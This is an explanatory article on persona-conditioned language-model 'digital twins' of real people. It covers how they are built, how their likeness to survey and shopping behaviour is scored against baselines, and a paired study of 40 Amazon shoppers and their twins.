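# Digital-twin agents built from real participants: do persona-conditioned language models reproduce human behaviour?

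## Digital-twin agents and how a person is written into a prompt

Survey researchers and marketers now use "digital twin" to mean a large language model that is given data about one real person and instructed to respond as that person would. Engineers had long used the term for a computer model of a particular machine, such as a jet engine. The data about the person usually come from a survey and may include age, income, shopping habits and personality scores, sometimes hundreds of answers in all. A researcher can then ask the twin and the person the same new question and check how closely their answers agree.

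A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the words so far. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, write this as a conditional probability distribution, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). After "Can you come", the word "home" is more probable than "bananas"; after "Can you eat", the reverse is true. The program draws a word according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process until it has produced a whole answer. The text it starts from is the prompt. A digital twin relies only on the fact that earlier words change the probabilities of later ones. A prompt that opens with a description of a retired farmer in Nebraska raises the probability of answers associated with such people in the model's training text.

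A persona is text describing a person. Persona injection means putting that text in the prompt and instructing the model to answer or act as that person. The base model is the language model before it receives any personal information. An agent is a language model that takes actions in steps, such as clicking and typing on a website, rather than only answering questions. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes agents that run errands for a user, like reserving a flight, from agents that simulate how people behave. Digital-twin agents are the second kind, so when one puts a chair in a shopping cart, it is predicting what the real person would have picked.

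### Invented characters, silicon samples and twins

A persona need not describe a real person. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a simulated town with 25 inhabitants and wrote a paragraph about each, giving an occupation and some relationships with neighbours. They gave one character the wish to throw a Valentine's Day party, and over two days of game time the characters invited one another, made new acquaintances and gathered for the party. The researchers evaluated whether this behaviour was believable, but could not test its accuracy because none of the 25 characters represented a real person.

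The year before, Argyle and colleagues had started from real respondents to American election surveys. They rewrote each respondent's demographic answers as a first-person backstory ("Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative") and used OpenAI's GPT-3 to continue the text. They called the result a silicon sample, meaning a set of simulated respondents that stands for a population or a demographic group.

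The reasoning behind it is a piece of probability. Let V be a vote and B a backstory. A model trained on internet text has picked up both how people with a given backstory vote, P(V | B), and how common each backstory is among people who write online, P(B). The electorate does not look like the internet, so the model's overall vote estimate comes out skewed. Argyle and colleagues keep P(V | B) and swap in the mix of backstories from a nationally representative survey:

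P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B in the survey), summed over all backstories B.

The result then depends entirely on P(V | B), which the reweighting does not change. The team generated one silicon subject for each human participant, as one would for digital twins, but they compared groups with groups. They write that their method does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual.

Another early paper, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022), used much thinner personas, each consisting of only a title and a surname. The prompt is written as the record of an experiment with the result missing (Ms. Olson has read a sentence and indicated that it was…), and changing the name creates a new participant. Larger models reproduced the known findings of three classic experiments, including a version of Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in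 which participants believed they were giving electric shocks. In a fourth experiment, on estimating obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium, most of the participants simulated with the newer models gave exactly correct answers, and their personas included no information about what they wouldn't know.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave a model single-sentence personas ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian" and asked whether a hardware store may fairly raise the price of a $15 snow shovel after a storm. The left-leaning personas objected more, and larger increases drew more objections. But in about half of the combinations of persona and price, all 100 runs returned the same rating, so the single-sentence personas produced little variation within each political type.

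Getting the same answer on every run is a problem for silicon samples, because the usual procedure treats each run as one draw from the answers that people matching the persona would give. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that answered A in all 200 runs, although it put A at 70% and B at 30% when asked for the whole distribution in a single reply. A silicon sample built from those runs would leave out the 30% of people the model itself expected to answer B. A digital twin represents one person, who gives one answer at a time, so a fixed reply is not a defect in itself, provided that replies differ between twins in the way that the people differ.

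Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, distinguish digital twins from silicon samples by what the persona contains. A coarse persona holds a few demographic facts and represents a segment, while a detailed one holds rich data about a single person. They add that a researcher can later combine twins into any segment but cannot break a segment persona down into individuals. I would also put some weight on what the synthetic answers are compared with. Suchecki and Florès (November 2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and checked each against that participant's own answers. The synthetic answers were close to what is typical for the profile but barely tracked the individual. So a prompt can start from one real person and still produce, in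 effect, a member of a silicon sample.

Twins with much richer personas date from November 2024, when Park, Zou and colleagues first presented simulations of 1,052 American adults they had interviewed (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 2024). The interview transcripts were not public. In 2025 a Columbia University group released Twin-2K-500, an open dataset for building twins of about 2,000 people. DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025) lists the dataset alongside the group's later tests of it.

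### Building a twin

Building a digital twin begins with collecting data about a person, and research groups differ most in how much they collect. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, gave online shoppers a fifteen-minute survey. Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed each person for about two hours, producing transcripts of about 6,500 words. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used each person's answers to more than 500 questions from Twin-2K-500, roughly 128,000 characters of text. Kinzinger and Hartmann used existing data from a German household panel that has run since 1984, because companies mostly hold data of that kind, accumulated over years for other purposes.

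Some of a participant's answers must be kept out of the persona so that they can be used for testing. If the persona already records that a woman distrusts advertising, and the test asks whether she trusts advertising, the model only has to copy the answer. Kinzinger and Hartmann therefore set aside 183 of their 949 questions for testing alone. Park, Zou and colleagues went further and removed test questions that overlapped in substance with one another or with the interview.

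Next the researcher turns the answers into text. One way is to write a narrative summary of the person, from a paragraph to a few pages long, which a language model often drafts. The other is to keep the raw questions and answers in order, as if the person had just answered them. A summary is short and a human can check it quickly, but its writer, whether a person or a model, has chosen what to leave out. The raw record keeps every answer but can make the prompt very long.

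Then comes the instruction to act as the person. For a shopper, a short persona prompt of the summary kind might read as follows (the person and the details are invented):

> You are a 41-year-old school administrator in Ohio. You live with your partner and two children, and your household earns between $60,000 and $80,000 a year. You shop online two or three times a month, usually in the evening. You read the one-star reviews first and you distrust sponsored results. On a personality questionnaire you scored high on conscientiousness and low on extraversion. You describe your shopping like this: "I leave things in the cart for days and then buy the cheaper one." You need a desk chair for your home office and can spend up to $250. Answer every question and take every step as this person would.

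Most of this persona comes from ticked boxes on a survey. The personality line reduces a couple of dozen ratings to "high" and "low", so a reader can't tell whether she is slightly or extremely reserved. Only the sentence about the cart is in her own words, and it may well be a better predictor of the chair she ends up with than her income is. A raw version of the persona would list every survey question and the option she chose, including the question about how often she shops online.

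Once the persona is in the prompt, the researcher adds the new question, usually with its answer options, and runs the model. A language model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so the software sends the whole persona again with every question. The researcher then records the response in a form that can be scored. Models don't always reply with just an option number, and Kinzinger and Hartmann used a second model to convert replies into scoreable answers. The conversion failed for 0.32% of the more than two million responses in their study.

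Every twin's answers also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours the most probable words. Repeated runs of a twin give nearly the same answer at a low temperature and vary more at a higher one. Sun and colleagues set it to 0.2 for consistency, while Horton and colleagues set it to 1. The variation added by a high temperature is randomness in the model and gives no extra information about the person.

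### Acting on a website

A survey twin needs one run per question. A shopping agent needs many, because each action changes what is on the screen. The software that drives it repeats a short cycle:

1. Observe: the software reads the current web page and reduces it to the parts that matter, such as product titles, prices, buttons and messages.
2. Plan: the model receives the persona, the task, the record of earlier steps and the reduced page, and writes or revises a plan.
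3. Act: the model names one action, and the software carries it out in a browser.
4. Store: the software adds the action and its result to the record, and the cycle starts again.

In Sun and colleagues' set-up, which uses an existing program called UXAgent, the model can take six actions: click, type, type and submit, clear, go back, and terminate. The Ohio shopper's agent might search for "ergonomic desk chair under $250", open the second result, find that the price has risen to $270, and go back. It would continue until it put a chair in the cart or terminated without one.

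Small differences grow in such a loop. A survey twin's wrong answer does not carry over to the next question, but an agent whose first search differs from the person's sees different products from then on, so its later choices can resemble the person's only in general type.

The record also gets long, so the 2023 town simulation stored everything that happened to a character as sentences in a file and, at each new step, retrieved the entries that scored highest on relevance, recency and importance. The model also periodically condensed entries into general conclusions, a step called reflection, and wrote those back into the file. Removing the memory, the reflection or the planning made the characters less believable. The most common failures were not retrieving a memory, adding invented details to a real one, and speaking in a stiffly formal manner that came from the language model.

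### Personal data in the prompt, or in the model

Persona injection does not change the base model, whereas fine-tuning continues its training on new examples, here records of human answers, and so adjusts the numerical weights that determine its predictions. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe the best-known case, Centaur, for which Marcel Binz and colleagues trained an open model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur's predictions improved for participants who were not in the training data, and carried over to new tasks.

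Training on thousands of strangers teaches a model how people in general behave in experiments, including the mistakes they make, but data about the school administrator in Ohio still have to come from the prompt. Prompting needs no training run and works with any commercial model, but it inherits that model's tendencies. Binz's group has since reported that the training used to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it less like people.

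Developers can also combine training with prompting. Park, Zou and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions used in the test, then supplied each new person's own data. This is a fair way to find out how much a person's data could reveal, but it is less useful to a company with a new product, which has no earlier answers about the product to train on.

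### The market for simulated respondents

Buyers mostly want speed and low cost. Kinzinger and Hartmann note that surveys and interviews are slow and expensive, and that some people, such as senior executives, are hard to reach at all. Sun and colleagues make a similar case for software, since companies change AI shopping assistants weekly or even daily, while a conventional user study takes weeks to plan, recruit for and analyse. Social scientists want to try out studies cheaply before running them. Horton and colleagues ran their experiments in minutes for very little money, and propose simulation mainly as a way to pilot a study, test the wording of its questions and estimate how many participants it needs, with real people still needed to confirm the result. Others hope to answer questions that nobody can ethically or practically test on a population, such as how it would react to an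 economic shock.

By 2026 this demand had produced a sizeable industry. Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, who worked on both the simulated town and the interview study, co-founded the Palo Alto company Simile, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised $100 million in February and another $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion. The pharmacy chain CVS used 400,000 of its "agentic twins" to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile puts its accuracy at 85 to 99%, which means little without knowing what counts as 100%. In Stanford HAI's account of the interview study, for instance, 85% means that the agents reproduced people's answers 85% as well as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

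Aaru, founded in 2024, simulates populations. Roytburg's *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients* (2026) describes thousands of agents, each with an age, income, gender and zip code, which the company assembles from sources such as card purchases and food-delivery orders and surveys in place of people. Its clients include McDonald's, Accenture and EY. Its last funding round had a headline valuation of $1 billion, though some investors bought in at a lower valuation. 虎嗅网's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, contrasts Simile's depth on individuals with Aaru's speed on groups, and notes that Aaru got the 2024 US election wrong. Roytburg reports that Aaru did better in New York's mayoral primary, where its simulation came within 2,000 votes of the final count.

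The pollster YouGov (2026) now promotes its own digital twins, while the Pew Research Center has tested synthetic samples against real opinion. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that these samples exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. Esomar, the market-research association, has published guidance for buyers. Unlike invented personas, twins of real people hold private data and can imitate an identifiable person, so Stanford HAI calls for consent and monitoring.

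Aaru's favourite sales example shows that buyers may not want a faithful copy of a respondent. EY had surveyed 3,600 wealthy people, and 82% said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after an inheritance. Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh says 20 to 30% actually do, and roughly 40% of the company's simulated respondents said they would. If he is right, the simulation predicted behaviour better than the survey did, but it imitated EY's respondents poorly, because good twins would have repeated the 82%.

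## How likeness between a person and a twin is measured

Suppose a company built a twin of each of the 3,600 wealthy people in EY's survey, and 82% of the twins said they would keep their parents' wealth manager. The total would match the survey exactly, but the twins that said no might not be the twins of the people who said no. If the twins' no answers were assigned at random, a twin would still agree with its person about 70% of the time (0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18). A program that always answered yes would agree 82% of the time.

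A claim that twins resemble people can mean that they get the average answer right, that they get the spread of answers right, or that each twin gets its own person right. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) use this distinction in *Item-Mean Surrogates* to explain why two groups disagree about the Columbia University twins. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, compared the twins' average accuracy with people's own consistency and found the result encouraging. Peng and colleagues measured how well the twins distinguished one person from another and found that they did so poorly.

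### Four people and one question

Four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 2, 4, 4 and 6. The table compares them with three groups of twins. The flat twins all answer 4, the shifted twins each answer one point higher than the person they model, and the scrambled twins give the four human answers in the wrong order.

| | Answers | Average | Spread ratio | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
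|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 4, 4, 6 | 4 | | | |
| Flat twins | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.833 | scored as 0 |
| Shifted twins | 3, 5, 5, 7 | 5 | 1 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Scrambled twins | 4, 2, 6, 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.667 | 0 |

Individual-level accuracy is the score that studies quote most:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between twin and person) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

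The flat twins miss by 2, 0, 0 and 2 points, an average of 1. The scale is 6 points long, so their accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. The shifted twins miss by 1 point every time, so they also get 0.833, even though they preserve all the differences between people and the flat twins preserve none.

Random answers also score well above 0 on this accuracy measure. On a 7-point scale, a random answer lands on average 12/7 points from a person who said 4 and 16/7 points from a person who said 2 or 6. The average for these four people is exactly 2 points, an accuracy of 0.667. To get near 0, a twin would have to answer at the opposite end of the scale from its person, such as 7 when the person said 1.

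The formula depends on the type of question. Kinzinger and Hartmann give 1 or 0 for unordered options such as a choice of religion, count the positions between answers for ordered options, and divide the distance between answers by the range for numbers. In the interview study, first issued as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) give credit on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, only when the twin picks the same option as the person. Under that rule the flat twins above would score 50% and the shifted twins 0%. Scores of 70% in two studies may therefore reflect quite different performance.

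Correlation across people measures whether the twins reproduce who scores higher than whom on one question. With h for a person's answer, t for the twin's, and a bar for an average over people:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(t − t̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²]

For the shifted twins this is 8/8 = 1. For the flat twins the numerator and denominator are both 0, so the correlation is undefined, and Peng and colleagues score such cases as 0. Correlation does not measure the level of the answers, and the shifted twins would still get 1 if their answers were all squeezed into a range of half a point. On a real question about feeling a lack of control, Peng and colleagues report that the full persona raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

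To combine many questions, researchers usually apply the Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], to each correlation, average the results, and convert that average back to a correlation. For correlations of 0.2 and 0.8, this gives 0.57, while the simple average is 0.50.

The average and the spread ratio in the table compare groups of answers, so they don't require matching each twin to a person. Peng and colleagues measure the difference in means with Glass's Δ, which is the twins' average minus the people's average, divided by the people's standard deviation. The human standard deviation here is 1.41 (dividing by the number of people), so Δ is 0 for the flat twins and 0.71 for the shifted ones. Peng and colleagues suggest comparing Δ with sampling error. The average of a random sample of n people misses the true average by about 1/√n standard deviations, so a Δ of one third is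 about as inaccurate as an estimate from nine people.

The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the twins' answers divided by that of the people's. A ratio below 1 means the twins are more alike than the people are. A ratio of 1 doesn't show whether the right twins are at the extremes. Two sets of answers can also have the same standard deviation but differently shaped distributions, so Park and colleagues add the earth mover's distance, which is the average number of steps along the scale that the twins' answers must move to make the two distributions identical. It is 0 for the scrambled twins, because together they give exactly the same answers as the people.

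### Average, spread and individual

A piece of algebra ties these measures together. If one squares each twin's miss and averages the squares, the result always splits into three parts:

average squared miss = (t̄ − h̄)² + (SD of twins − SD of people)² + 2 × SD of twins × SD of people × (1 − r)

The three parts measure error in the average, the spread and the individual, in that order. The flat twins score 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, so all of their error is missing spread. The shifted twins score 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, all of it from the average. The scrambled twins score 0 + 0 + 4 = 4, the worst of the three, even though they match the average and spread exactly. The first two kinds of likeness therefore don't imply the third.

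The same formula explains why accurate twins tend to be too alike. Suppose the twins' averages are right and the correlation r across people is only 0.2. If the twins have the full human spread, their average squared error is 1.6 times the variance of the human answers. Giving every twin the average human answer lowers the error to 1.0 times that variance. Twins with the full human spread beat the average answer only when r is above 0.5, and for any r the error is smallest when the spread ratio equals r. So a developer who tunes weakly informed twins for small errors will narrow their spread, and one who widens it will usually make accuracy worse. Individual-level accuracy uses plain distances instead of squares, but it favours a narrow spread in much the same way.

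Ahn and colleagues point out that randomly shuffling the twins' answers to a question leaves the average and distribution unchanged but removes the match between each person and their twin. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, extend this argument to experiments, where twins with scrambled answers can still reproduce a treatment's average effect.

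They also point out that the shifted twins are more useful than they look, because their error can be corrected. A researcher who asks one of the four people the question will find that the twin's answer is a point too high, and can subtract a point from every twin's answer to get all four right. The flat twins can't be corrected this way, because real answers can fix an error that all twins share but can't supply information about individuals that the predictions lack. If a researcher estimates a population's average answer by combining a small human sample with a very large number of twins, the twins can reduce the number of people needed by at most a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's. That is at most 25% for a correlation of 0.5 and 4% for a correlation of 0.2.

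### Three questions and an easy high score

Correlation can also run the other way, across questions for one person. The researcher takes all of Ana's answers and all of her twin's answers and checks whether they go up and down together. Here are the four people again with two more questions, which have different averages:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Correlation of this person's answers with the averages |
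|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.87 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Carla | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.87 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 2 | |

A forecaster who knows only the average answers to the three questions, 4, 6 and 2, predicts those answers for each person. Across questions, these predictions correlate with the four people's answers at 0.93 on average, but the forecaster scores 0 on every question when the correlation is computed across people. The 0.93 comes entirely from nearly everyone agreeing more with question 2 than with question 3.

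A twin's personality scores can correlate well with a person's even if the twin only reflects what is typical of people in general. In Toubia and colleagues' sample, the average score is 4.00 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.71 for neuroticism, so a stranger who guesses that a participant is more agreeable than neurotic will usually be right. In the latest version of their study, Park and colleagues report that twins built from a few demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73 over the five personality traits, but their errors on each score were as large as those from guessing the sample average for every participant. Ahn and colleagues used averages as predictions for the questions from Peng and colleagues' studies, and these scored 0.415, compared with 0.350 for the twins.

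Twins can also fail in the opposite way. If their answers ranked the four people perfectly on every question but were four points too low on question 2 and four points too high on question 3, the correlation across people would be 1, but the correlation across questions would be negative for all four. A reported correlation is hard to interpret unless the study says which kind it is.

To score many questions at once without this problem, Ahn and colleagues subtract the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the twin's prediction. They then pool all the pairs and square the correlation to get what they call de-meaned R². The forecaster's predictions all become 0 after the subtraction, so it scores 0. Twins score 1 if their predictions are exactly right, but also if their deviations from the human averages are only proportional to the people's deviations. Because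 the subtraction uses the human average, a twin group that is too high on some questions and too low on others also loses points.

### What to compare a score with

An accuracy of 0.75 is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers compare it with other scores from the same formula. They apply the formula to predictions that use less information, or to the answer the person gives when asked the same question again.

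Random answers are the weakest baseline. They show how much of the score comes from the formula, and Peng and colleagues' random answers scored 0.629. A stronger baseline is the empty persona, a language model that gets the question but no information about the person. Its score shows what the base model has learned about people in general. An empty persona should have no correlation across people, but Peng and colleagues found 0.080, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model's answers varied with the version. Part of a twin's correlation can therefore come from differences between question versions.

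The demographics-only persona is a stricter test because it shows whether hundreds of survey answers add anything to age, sex and income. Park and colleagues build it from five facts (age, gender, race, political ideology and party), Peng and colleagues from 14, and Kinzinger and Hartmann from 38. A rich persona can more easily outperform one built from five facts than one built from 38, so the gains that the three studies report over "demographics" are not directly comparable.

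The item-mean baseline predicts the average human answer to each question for everyone. Ahn and colleagues predict each person's answer from the average of the other participants, since otherwise the person's own answer would contribute to the prediction. Unordered options have no average, so the nearest counterpart is the most common answer. Accuracy is based on the sum of absolute differences, so the hardest constant prediction to beat is the median, not the mean.

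The item-mean baseline is a fair test of whether a twin represents a particular person, because the baseline contains nothing about that person. If a twin only ties it, the result doesn't show that the twin represents them. Some researchers object that the baseline is unfair, because a company with a new question doesn't have the average human answer and may want the twins to provide it. Ahn and colleagues cite a group that left such baselines out for this reason. A twin that ties the baseline without any human answers to the question is still useful.

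Shuffling the twins tests the same claim more directly. The researcher scores each twin's unchanged predictions against a different participant. If the score hardly changes, the twins are interchangeable. When Ahn and colleagues reshuffled one set of twins 10,000 times, de-meaned R² fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%, so those twins carried a little information about the people they were modelled on.

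At the top end stands the person's own repeat answer. People change their minds, misread questions and click carelessly, and nobody should expect a twin to predict that. So researchers ask the same questions again some weeks later and compute:

normalised accuracy = (twin's accuracy) / (accuracy of the person's second answers as a prediction of the first)

In the first version of their study, Park and colleagues divided their agents' raw accuracy, 68.85%, by participants' consistency with their own earlier answers, 81.25%, to get the well-known figure of 85%. This normalised accuracy can be high even for random answers. In Toubia and colleagues' data, people matched their own earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy and random answers scored 59.17%, so random answers have a normalised accuracy of 72%, compared with 88% for the twins. The twins covered 56% of the distance from the random score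 to the repeat score. Park and colleagues now report raw accuracy alongside people's consistency in their main text and give the ratio in the supplement.

The ratio also depends on how long researchers wait before asking participants the same questions again. Opinions drift, so people's answers match their earlier ones less closely after two years than after two weeks, and the longer wait gives the same twin a higher score.

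Normalised accuracy can exceed 1. Take a person whose answer to a question is 3, 4 or 5 with equal chance on any day. Two of her answers differ by 0.89 points on average, but a twin that always says 4 misses by only 0.67, for a normalised accuracy of 1.04. Comparing her two answers includes her day-to-day variation twice, while comparing the twin's answer with one of hers includes it only once. The same applies to correlations. If people's two sets of answers correlate at 0.61, a perfect predictor of everything stable about them would correlate with one set at √0.61 = 0.78. Spearman's correction accounts for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of two reliabilities, one for the people and one for the twins. Squaring 0.78 gives 0.61 again, which is why Ahn and colleagues treat the repeat correlation as the ceiling for de-meaned R².

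### Scoring what a shopping agent does

Agents produce a series of actions, so likeness can't be measured as distance on a scale. For example, the school administrator from Ohio might search for a chair, filter by price, open chair B, open chair D, read D's reviews and put D in the cart. Her twin might search, open chair A, open chair D and put D in the cart.

Exact match is the share of cases in which the twin's action is identical to the person's. The twin gets a perfect score on the final choice but only one out of six when each step is compared, because after the search the two never take the same action at the same step.

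The F1 score ignores the order and compares what each of them did. Precision is the share of the twin's actions that the person also took, here 3 of 4. Recall is the share of the person's actions that the twin also took, here 3 of 6. F1 combines them so that a low value on either pulls the score down:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.6

F1 is also common in a simpler task, where the model predicts a real shopper's next type of action from everything they did before it. Suppose 95 of 100 next actions are clicks and 5 are purchases. A model that always predicts a click has an exact match of 95%. Its F1 is 0.97 for clicks and 0 for purchases, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.49. Always predicting a click is like always predicting the average answer in a survey, and the low macro-F1 makes this weakness visible.

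Edit distance takes order into account by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Turning the administrator's session into her twin's takes 3 edits: deleting the price filter, replacing chair B with chair A, and deleting the reviews. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives 0.5, where 0 means identical sessions. All edits count equally, so leaving without buying adds no more to the distance than glancing at a different chair. The result also depends on how finely the researcher records actions. If chairs A and B are both logged only as "opened a product", they become the same action and the distance drops to 2.

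Two strangers shopping for a desk chair will both search, open a few products and buy one. The edit distance between a shopper and her twin therefore needs to be compared with the distance between that shopper and somebody else's twin, just as survey scores do.

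## A paired experiment with forty shoppers and their twins

In September 2025 Sun and colleagues published a study in which 40 people shopped with an AI assistant on Amazon, and a digital twin of each person then did the same shopping. They describe it as the first measurement of how well language-model agents can simulate specific people in a multi-step shopping task. They recorded what each person and twin bought, clicked and typed, and how each rated the experience afterwards.

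The assistant was Rufus, a chatbot on Amazon's site. Customers describe what they want in ordinary words, and Rufus recommends products and suggests follow-up questions they can click. The researchers wanted to know whether twins could stand in for customers when a company tests such an assistant. *What 40 real shoppers and their AI doubles revealed* (Bhatia, 2026) reports an interview about the results with Dakuo Wang, the study's corresponding author. It appeared on the website of Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants and supplied those in this study.

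### The shoppers

Sun and colleagues recruited 50 Americans, of whom 40 (22 women and 18 men, aged 21 to 59) finished every task and survey. Each participant began with a fifteen-minute survey, with some questions adapted from the project behind OPeRA, a dataset of recorded shopping sessions.

The first part covered gender, age, city, education, income, employment and household. Participants also wrote three sentences describing themselves and three about their daily routine. The second part covered how often they bought online, how much they spent a month, whether they paid for fast delivery, and how confident they felt choosing a monitor, a chair, a summer outfit or a jacket. They then rated their agreement with twelve statements. Eight of these came from the Consumer Styles Inventory, a questionnaire about how people shop, with items on brand loyalty, novelty, value for money and shopping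 for fun. The third part measured the Big Five with 50 short statements, ten for each trait, such as "Leave my belongings around". Participants could also give their Myers-Briggs type, one of sixteen personality types built from four either-or preferences.

Next, they installed a browser extension that logged clicks, typing, scrolling, page changes and tab switches, but skipped login, profile and checkout pages. When a participant clicked a recommended product or a suggested question, a pop-up prompted them to explain the click.

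Every participant did two shopping tasks. One group looked for a $400 monitor with the highest possible resolution and an outfit, costing up to $200, for a summer wedding with a green theme. The other group looked for an $800 ergonomic chair and a waterproof hiking jacket costing up to $200. Sun and colleagues call the monitor and chair tasks utilitarian and the clothing tasks hedonic, meaning that people shop for such things partly for pleasure. The instructions required participants to put a product in the cart in the utilitarian tasks, but in the hedonic tasks only if they found something they wanted. Sessions ended at the cart, without a purchase.

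That made 80 human sessions of about six minutes each. After each one, participants rated their satisfaction with the product and a series of statements about Rufus from 1 to 5, and answered open questions about what had helped or frustrated them.

### The twins

The twins ran on UXAgent, which Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed for testing a website on simulated visitors before inviting real ones. In the original program, a researcher supplies one example persona and a demographic mix, and a language model writes as many more personas as needed. Sun and colleagues replaced these invented personas with ones based on their participants.

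UXAgent runs a slower loop alongside its cycle of observing, planning, acting and storing. The slower loop handles reflection and generates thoughts unrelated to the task, to imitate a wandering mind. Both loops write to the same record, so a conclusion from the slow loop can change the next plan in the fast one. A longer version of *UXAgent* (2025) reports that one step takes about eight seconds.

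The program strips out images and page layout and passes only text to the model, so a twin choosing a green outfit for a wedding has to rely on the product's title and description. This matters much less when the twin is choosing a monitor.

Before the Rufus study, there was little evidence that UXAgent's visitors behave like people. Lu and colleagues gave 60 invented shoppers the goal "buy a jacket" on a test site, and 45 of them bought one. Five user-experience researchers examined the sessions and rated them, on average, 3.0 out of 5 for realism and 3.4 for helpfulness. One objected that real users "won't think like that". Lu and colleagues acknowledged that they had made no quantitative comparison between the agents' behaviour and that of real shoppers. Sun and colleagues made that comparison in the Rufus study.

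The researchers wrote a prose persona for each participant and gave it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. Each twin received the same two tasks as its participant, used Rufus on the live Amazon site, and afterwards answered the same survey from its own record of the session. The twins' 80 sessions compare with the participants' as follows.

| | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
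| Messages sent to Rufus | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Words in the first message | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Characters in all messages | 120 | 218 |
| Recommended products clicked | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Suggested questions clicked | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| All clicks | 11.7 | 5.6 |
| All recorded actions | 27.3 | 10.3 |
| Satisfaction with the product (1–5) | 4.5 | 3.97 |
| Choices that duplicated someone else's in the same group | 23% | 45% |

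### Buying, talking and rating

Sun and colleagues report the study's highest score, an F1 of 0.9, for the decision to buy or not. The human shoppers put something in the cart in all 80 sessions, and their twins did so in 76.

Only the 40 outfit and jacket sessions allowed leaving without a purchase. Suppose the four twins that didn't buy were all in those sessions. Then 36 twins bought, each matching a person who bought, so precision is 36/36 = 1. Recall is 36/40 = 0.9, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.947, which fits the reported figure. A program that always buys would score 1 on all three measures, so it would beat the twins on recall and F1 without a persona or a language model.

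Four twins left but none of the people did, so the data can't show whether twins can predict who will leave. The F1 for leaving is therefore 0 and the macro-F1 about 0.47. Sun and colleagues also write elsewhere that every agent session ended with a product in the cart, which contradicts the four that left. Most visits to a real online shop end without a purchase, and a study that paid participants and instructed them to shop was unlikely to capture that.

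People and their twins also sent similar numbers of messages. People sent 1.9 per session and twins 2.1, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 either way, so the data are compatible with twins sending slightly fewer messages than people or about 30% more. Most people sent one or two messages, so the count had little room to vary.

The ratings mostly agreed as well. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between people and twins in their ratings of how well Rufus's replies matched the query, or of coherence, enjoyment, helpfulness or trust. With 80 sessions on each side, a test like theirs would miss a true gap of a third of a standard deviation nearly half the time. The larger problem is that they used Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two separate groups, so shuffling which twin was paired with which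 person would not change any of these results. Their analysis of message counts also ignores the pairing, and they include no correlation across people for either measure.

Sun and colleagues also compared the opening messages. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computed the cosine similarity between each shopper's list and their twin's, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated messages. The average was 0.49, and they concluded that people and twins began alike, typically with the product and the budget. But both had just read the same task description, which names the product and the budget, so two strangers' opening messages might be just as similar. Bhatia also describes the openings differently, reporting that people's first questions were long and vague and often didn't make the type of product clear.

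### Different products by different routes

Twins chose exactly the same product as their participants in 1 of 80 sessions (1.3%). In one of the other sessions, participant 18 chose an LG 4K monitor and the twin chose an MSI monitor with the same resolution.

This is a strict test. Amazon lists many monitors that a buyer might be equally happy with, and the same person might well pick a different one a week later. Rufus can also give different replies to the same question, as Bhatia notes of such assistants in general, so the person and the twin may not have seen the same recommendations. No participant did a task twice, so the highest realistic score is unknown, though it is certainly well below 100%.

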